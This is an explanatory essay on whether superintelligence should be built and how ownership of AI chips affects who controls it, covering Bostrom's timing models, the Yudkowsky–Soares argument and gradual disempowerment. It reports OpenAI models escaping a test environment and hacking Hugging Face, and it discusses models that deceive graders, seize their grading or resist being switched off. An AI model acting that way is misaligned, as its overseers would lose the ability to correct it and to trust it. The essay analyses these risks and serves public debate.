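# Whether to Build Artificial General Intelligence, and How Access to Hardware Affects Who Controls It

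## The systems, the hardware they need and the two questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are working towards one or both by training models on huge amounts of data, using huge numbers of specialised chips. People disagree about whether anyone should build such systems. They also disagree about who should own the chips, which are expensive and mostly owned by a few companies. Owning them gives those companies a large say in what AI does and whom it serves. Some people want ownership spread widely, while others want it limited to a few owners under supervision.

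### What counts as AGI

*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu on why the industry still cannot agree what AGI is, gives a history of the term. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated weapons production that almost nobody noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed the term anew as a book title. By then "artificial intelligence" also covered chess programs and spam filters, and Legg's circle wanted a name for the older goal of building a machine with all-round intelligence.

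Definitions of AGI measure different things. OpenAI's charter sets an economic test, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out economics and defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score and is tested with tasks adapted from those psychologists give people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability office workers use every day. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes the levels that researchers at DeepMind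 prefer: a "competent" AGI does as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. The researcher François Chollet would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it can already do.

Each of these has drawn objections. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so OpenAI's test relies on a value judgement. Human ability is no firmer a standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that nobody has agreed on a set of tasks, a way of adding up abilities, or a budget of resources for the comparison. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*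 (2026) goes further, arguing that human cognition is itself specialised, so a machine that matched it would still not be general.

People also confuse the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers breadth alone sufficient for AGI and holds that it arrived with those early models. Others use "AGI" for what Musser's interviewees would call superintelligence.

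The definition of AGI once had financial consequences. Under an October 2025 contract, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, and a panel of experts would have had to verify any announcement that it had, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 the two companies had replaced that condition with fixed dates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now dismisses AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

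A law permitting or forbidding AGI would have to choose one of these definitions, and under some of them AGI already exists. Superintelligence is a somewhat better target for a law. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) defines it as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary technological and economic change far faster than people are used to. Almost everyone would recognise such a system once it was running, but a prohibition would have to apply just before that point, where the line is as blurred as ever.

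### What the leading systems can do in December 2026

The strongest models on sale are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. All of them work as agents. Given a goal, they operate a computer, write and run programs, and keep working for hours or days. In one demonstration, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with windows, drivers and an installer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The same model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)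 reports that when OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

Results on ordinary work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

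Much of the evidence about pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, that an agent should complete with a given reliability. The result depends heavily on the reliability chosen. Huxiu puts Astra's horizon at 12 hours for a 50% chance of success and 70 minutes for 80%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found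 none of the results useful.

One reason for the gap is how companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and a program rewards those that work. This is easy to set up for code and mathematics but hard for tasks like choosing a research direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data inside OpenAI and Google that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in messy real work, and that the discrepancy is growing.

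After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, however, METR's researchers estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot test the estimate. It still deserves weight because the researchers saw that evidence. The estimate does not directly contradict Naam, because a company can speed up its progress on well-specified tasks while its agents still fail at a lot of everyday work.

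The leading companies say openly that they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Altman says that people at OpenAI talk less about AGI than about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and OpenAI's former chief scientist founded a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term AGI and now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the capabilities that AI still lacks.

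### From chips to a working system

Compute is the computing capacity needed to train or run an AI system. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Because chip models differ in computing power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with the H100, introduced by the American company Nvidia in 2022.

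A model starts as an enormous set of numbers, called weights, with no useful pattern in them. During training, chips repeatedly run text or other data through the model, compare its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it is called inference. The chips use the weights to compute an answer to a question, one piece at a time, without changing the weights.

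Training a model takes far more computation than answering a question with it. Engineers use a rule of thumb that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and that inference takes about two per weight for each token of output. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Training then takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 in practice delivers perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so a single chip would need some 9,500 years and a cluster of 100,000 would need about five weeks. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations, 60 billion times fewer than training. The limit on running the model is mostly memory. At one byte per weight, the model takes up a terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model fits on 13 chips, and two ordinary eight-chip servers provide 16.

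The numbers are illustrative, but their scale is realistic, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas. Even two servers cost far more than most households can afford, and they can serve only a limited number of users at once. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) explains that each answer costs little, but inference can cost more in total than training once a model gives hundreds of millions of answers.

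### Four kinds of access

When people say that everyone should have access to advanced AI, they may mean any of four things.

The most common way to use a model is to rent it. A customer sends requests to a company's model over the internet and pays by the amount of text, at present $8 per million tokens sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that it returns. Renting lets someone with no capital use a model that was very expensive to make, but the company still controls who can use it and for what. OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. The general public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The best model may not be available to rent at all.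 The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the companies keep unreleased models more powerful than the public ones.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may copy. Once someone has downloaded them, the model's maker cannot take them back, raise the price or see what that person does with them. A holder with some skill can also train away the model's refusals. Running the model still requires suitable chips, and someone without them has to rent them, usually from a cloud provider. The largest providers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that own very large fleets of data centres. Someone who rents chips no longer depends on the model's maker but does depend on the cloud provider, which is easier to replace.

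People who own hardware that can run the weights also don't have to rent it from a company. No company can then cut them off or read their traffic, and a government would have to go to them in person. But their hardware limits how much work the AI can do. The operating system described above took more than 1,000 agents working for eight days. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A family with one machine and a company with 100,000 chips could have the same weights, but the company could do far more work with them. Owners also depend on someone else for newer models, and a machine that runs only old weights falls behind.

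The remaining kind of hardware can train a new model. Its owner decides what the model learns to do, which safeguards it has, who may use it and whether to release it. Industry has long dominated this kind of training. Vipra and Myers West noted in 2023 that the largest academic model had used about 1% as much compute as the largest industrial one. If METR is right that AI now speeds up AI development, the advantage also compounds, because whoever trains the strongest model is the first to use it in building the next.

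### Three dangers, and how they pull against one another

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models acted against human wishes, but people regained command of them, so this was a failure of containment rather than a full loss of control. The usual remedy for loss of control is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims that its makers or users intend.

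In cases of misuse, the system obeys a person who wants to do serious harm. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed in its "critical" class for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. That ability would be useful to both attackers and security engineers.

Concentration of power means that a small group gains lasting dominance over everyone else through its control of AI. Alignment may not prevent this, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence would serve whoever commanded it. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises both possibilities, that such a system could give its designer enormous power or escape human control entirely.

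People disagree sharply about how likely any of this is and how soon it could happen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. The magazine calls such a short timetable an outlier even among those who worry most.

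A measure against one danger can make another worse. Suppose a government requires the owner of every large cluster to register it, and lets inspectors see what the chips are doing and stop them. A group could then no longer train a model for designing weapons in secret. But the inspectorate would know what every serious developer was building, and could delay a rival's project for months while quickly approving its own government's. Whoever took control of the inspectorate would gain a power that no one had before. Bostrom and colleagues accept a trade-off of this kind. They write that if AI leads to the discovery of a cheap means of destroying humanity, containing it could require extreme forms of surveillance and global agreement, and that it might even be better to favour a path on which one actor becomes strong enough to stabilise the world. People who fear that actor more than the weapon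 would see this path as the greater danger.

### The two questions

The first question is whether anyone should build superintelligence and, if so, when and under what conditions. The second is how risk and power would shift if many people, rather than a few companies and states, owned the hardware to run such systems.

The answer to either question limits the possible answers to the other. Someone who says "not yet" to building AGI needs a way to stop everyone else from building it, and the obvious place to intervene is the training cluster, because 100,000 chips and their electricity supply are hard to hide. That person cannot consistently want training hardware to spread without supervision, but can still want every household to own a machine that runs existing models, provided the owners cannot pool their machines to train new ones.

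The choice of who should have the hardware also constrains the choice of whether to build AGI. Someone who wants training hardware in many independent hands has largely settled the second question in favour of building, since any halt would last only until the least cautious owner broke it. A lasting halt depends on some authority that can deny the hardware to others, so those who favour a halt because they fear AI also have to say whom they would trust with that authority.

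## The case for building superintelligence soon

The main argument for building superintelligence soon is that, although it is dangerous, going without it is dangerous too. Disease and old age will kill everyone now alive unless something stops them, and a superintelligence might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people should want superintelligence to be launched if they care only about how long and how well those now alive will live.

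### An operation that might kill the patient

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. The patient also has to consider whether a more skilful surgeon will be available later. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which several writers have used. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but about 170,000 people die every day, so humanity would not be safe if it chose not to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies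 that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

A failed operation, however, kills only the patient, who agreed to it, while a failed superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who objected, and prevent future generations from being born. Readers made this point in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom answered many of his critics. He deliberately leaves out future generations and counts only the interests of existing people, which he calls a "person-affecting" perspective. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

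### Whether to launch at all

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If it is launched, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live some 1,400 years on average before a fatal accident. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

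The general formula uses yearly death rates and the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. A constant yearly risk m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so launching now is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

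The high threshold depends on superintelligence reversing ageing. If it added only 20 years, raising the average to 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Slow delivery matters much less. If the treatments took ten years to reach people after the launch, and people kept dying at the old rate until then, the threshold would still be about 96%.

In the forum, Bostrom denied that the model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable". It shows only that life expectancy would go up, and it does not account for how the gains and losses differ between people.

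### How long to wait

Safety research may lower the risk, which is a reason to wait. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed share, g, every year. For a launch after t years, the average number of years people have left is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

where r = −ln(1 − g). The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the long lives of those who are still alive at the launch and survive it. The average is highest at

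t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

If the starting risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and 2.5% of people die each year, then r is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 0.0652/0.0243 = 2.68, and t* is 9.4 years, which matches the paper's table. In the first year, the risk falls from 50% to 45%, which outweighs the deaths of 2.5% of people. After 9.4 years, the risk is 18.6%. Another year would lower it by less than two percentage points, and that year's deaths would cancel the gain. Average life expectancy with this wait is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. But about 21% of people now alive would die during the wait, and the rest would face a 19% chance of dying at the launch.

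Bostrom's best waits for other cases range from nothing to decades:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

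(The paper misprints 31.4 as 14.3, an error a reader found by recomputing the table.) A long wait isn't worthwhile if safety improves fast, because the work is soon done, or if it hardly improves, because waiting gains little while people keep dying. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the paper's calculation is therefore to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance that everyone on Earth dies.

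The 2.5% death rate makes these waits too short. Bostrom gets it by treating people of every age as equally likely to die. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a ten-year wait than the model implies. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, the best wait in the worked case is about 20 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people's risk of dying would rise as they aged.

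### How much later years are worth

So far, every year of life has counted equally, however far in the future. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year count 3% less than the one before. The 1,400 years then count as about 33, and the 40 years as about 18. The highest risk worth taking under the go/no-go formula falls from 97% to about 44%, and the best wait in the worked case rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

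If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because people lose more by postponing it. If the difference in quality is large enough, a higher discount rate even favours an earlier launch, since impatient people do not want to put off the better life. Most people are also cautious about gambling with their remaining years, and few would accept a coin flip between doubling them and dying immediately. When Bostrom includes this caution too, the wait comes to 8.4 years.

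Bostrom concludes that such changes do not overturn the basic result. His conclusion is fair when safety improves by 10% a year or more, but not when it improves slowly. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting alone changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. His rates of progress are illustrative, and he advised readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

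### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more elaborate model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In his illustration, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and by 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%. On these assumptions, almost half the risk is gone within 16 months, so the best pause is usually short. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is nine months for a starting risk of 20% and 16 months for a starting risk of 50%.

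Bostrom then supposes that developers could also shorten the five years before AGI. If the starting risk is 50%, they should build AGI at once and then pause for 16 months, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, however, they have no reason to hurry.

He would also launch earlier if a system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. The tests in his model can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

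All this assumes that the burst of safety progress comes and that developers pause to use it. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. If the leader can't pause without losing its lead, hurrying to AGI only brings the danger sooner.

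Governments could impose a longer halt, but Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work could move to the military or to less careful countries, and a temporary halt could become permanent. Chips could keep improving until superintelligence runs on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. One reader objected that several items describe a halt that fails, so they don't count against a halt that works. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

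### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although Bostrom has influenced his thinking on AI as much as almost anyone. Häggström is struck that Bostrom omits future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also complains that Bostrom's models count people's well-being but mostly leave out what they want. He expects that an average person would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper also does not discuss consent, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

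Bostrom told forum readers that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks ethics may be complicated enough that philosophers should examine one part at a time. He also thinks governments act more like believers in that view than like people who care equally about everyone who might ever live. Governments spend far more on current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and leave large debts to later generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. He added that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

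On consent, Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that his analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it. But people can't individually opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation, so consent is harder to get and matters more.

Even a little concern for future generations greatly lengthens the recommended wait before launch. One reader reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*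 disputes that reasoning and argues for judging AI with the same tools as other policy questions.

The models also rely on averages, which don't show who dies and who gains. Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone shares the gain. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want an early launch most, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But they may also be the last to get the new treatments.

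Another reader focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The 97% threshold would then cover a deal in which 97% of people certainly die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find horrible. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not. The lottery would also make people's lives extremely unequal, which many object to in itself. But a 97% chance that everyone dies is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on.

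The models leave out outcomes that are worse than death. One reader worried that powerful people could align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude permanently. That would count as a successful launch in Bostrom's calculation if people lived long enough.

### What AI has delivered so far

No existing AI comes close to reversing ageing, but AI can now do original science, such as Fable 5.2's work in theoretical physics. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

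A computer can check a result like that quickly, but doctors have to test a drug on people for years, however clever its designer. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In Nature Medicine in 2025, Xu and colleagues reported a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. By the end, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works, so the drug needs larger trials.

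AI is already improving diagnosis. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference may be due to chance.

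The medical results make Bostrom's hopes more believable but weaken the case for hurrying. Neither result required superintelligence, and if lesser systems can lower death rates, fewer people would die during a delay. In Bostrom's example, if people knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. A reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow but that AI might speed it up, which he considers another reason to put any pause as late as possible. He doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments, such as rentosertib, need long trials.

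### Growth and protection from other disasters

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. This is a weak reason to risk extinction for those who are already comfortable, because extra money matters less to them than to people in poverty. Bostrom cites the economist Charles Jones, who found in 2024 that the risk worth taking for growth depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also helps people live longer, so much of the economic case depends on AI's medical benefits.

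Growth may also make the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that a society which develops faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period nearer. However, the paper considers acceleration that affects all sectors equally, and it makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for acceleration that directly adds to the danger. A race to superintelligence could easily fall under both exceptions.

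Bostrom adds that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid war and defend people against engineered diseases. One forum reader put the risk of nuclear war and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year. If we assume, generously, that any such disaster would kill everyone and that superintelligence would prevent them all, adding that 1% to the yearly death rate in the worked case shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 6.8. Meanwhile, systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people produce biological weapons. Bostrom argues that any pause at that stage should therefore be short, but the danger is equally a reason to stop before reaching that stage.

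## The case for not building it until it is shown to be safe

People who want to hold off on superintelligence can share all of Bostrom's hopes for it and still object to building it before anyone knows how to do so safely. Some expect it to kill everyone. Others think people could lose their influence over the economy and government even if every AI system stays obedient. Many also object that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without asking.

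### A machine with other aims

The bleakest argument comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Soares is its president. They write, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their argument comes down to five premises:

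1. Machines can become far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. No law of physics forbids it.
2. Developers grow modern AI by training it. They do not design it part by part, and they cannot read its aims off its weights.
3. A superintelligence would pursue aims, and training does not fix what those aims are.
4. Its aims would conflict with people's, and it would win the conflict.
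5. People would get no second attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

Premise 3 is the least obvious. Training rewards a model for its behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. If human graders reward a model for helpful answers, it may come to aim at helping people or at getting high grades. The graders can't tell which as long as both aims produce the same answers. The difference would show only once the model could deceive the graders or take over the grading. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplies energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but supply almost no energy.

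The conflict in premise 4 could arise without malice, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody around who might switch the system off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while people would start a real conflict controlling every factory and power station. That advantage would shrink if people let AI run more of the economy.

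Critics dispute different premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* rejects the idea that a superintelligence must pursue aims, and argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The book defines intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world, so anything superintelligent by that definition is already trying to bring something about. The objection was stronger when AI only answered questions. Fable 5.2 can now work towards a goal for eight days, although a person still sets the goal.

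Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company aims to automate work, complain that a book with such a title should contain far more evidence. Their complaint is strongest against the claim that training does not determine an AI's aims, because developers can check that claim on existing models. The evidence so far is mixed. Today's models mostly do what people ask, but the ones that broke into Hugging Face did not.

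Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds Yudkowsky and Soares's book less coherent than their earlier work and several of its premises poorly explained. She objects mainly to premise 5, which she thinks depends on a sudden leap in capability that the book never properly defends. If AI improves gradually, developers will see small failures first and can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even with gradual progress, some system will be the first able to overpower people, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one. Many people who share their fears still hope to make AI safe step by step. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls them incrementalists and explains that they prefer a moderate message to MIRI's blunt one, because moderation keeps governments and companies listening.

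A much lower risk of death than the book's title claims can justify waiting. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In Bostrom's basic model, some delay is best even at a 20% risk, provided that safety research makes reasonable progress.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

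Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that happens without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a plot by the machines. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because firms need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so an economy that neglected people would stop working.

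AI could remove that need gradually. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a company whose managers check every AI decision moves more slowly than rivals that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. As wages fall, people also lose power as customers. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, and the companies can use their growing wealth to get rules that suit them.

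In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but no longer decide much. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes the same process from a manager's point of view in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human. A chief executive whose rivals rely on AGI has to rely on it too. Its advice keeps proving good, and eventually the executive does little more than approve it. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand what the company was doing.

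Aguirre also fears AGI even if its owners can control it perfectly. A rival state would see such a system as a threat to its existence and might attack before the system was finished. He concludes that nobody should build AGI, let alone superintelligence, under present conditions.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In these accounts, each change speeds up the next and nothing slows the process. But people act on what they expect to happen, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. The prospect of losing their jobs or influence could lead people to organise against AI long before it took over. Already, about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, and 62% see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions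 without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Jedlička's argument makes it seem less likely that people would lose power without a struggle, but he also thinks the social conflict could be as disruptive as the technology. Strikes and boycotts work only while companies need workers and customers, so resistance would have to come early to be a safeguard. Countries that depend on oil income are a rough comparison. Several of their governments give citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

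If Kulveit and colleagues are right, proving that AI systems obey their owners would not show that the systems are safe for everyone else. Banning only superintelligence would not be enough either, because AGI short of superintelligence could replace most workers. People would also need some lasting source of income and power other than their work.

### Risk without consent

In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone else that AGI should exist. The complaint is harder to dismiss because some of the companies' own staff think the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, thinks present models pose a low risk but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jacob Coxon,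 who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Consent cannot require every person to agree, because one objector could then stop an airport from being built. With ordinary risks, people usually accept rules made by governments they elect, and courts can make companies pay for the harm they do. These protections don't work well for AGI, because most of the people at risk can't vote in the countries where the companies operate, and courts could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

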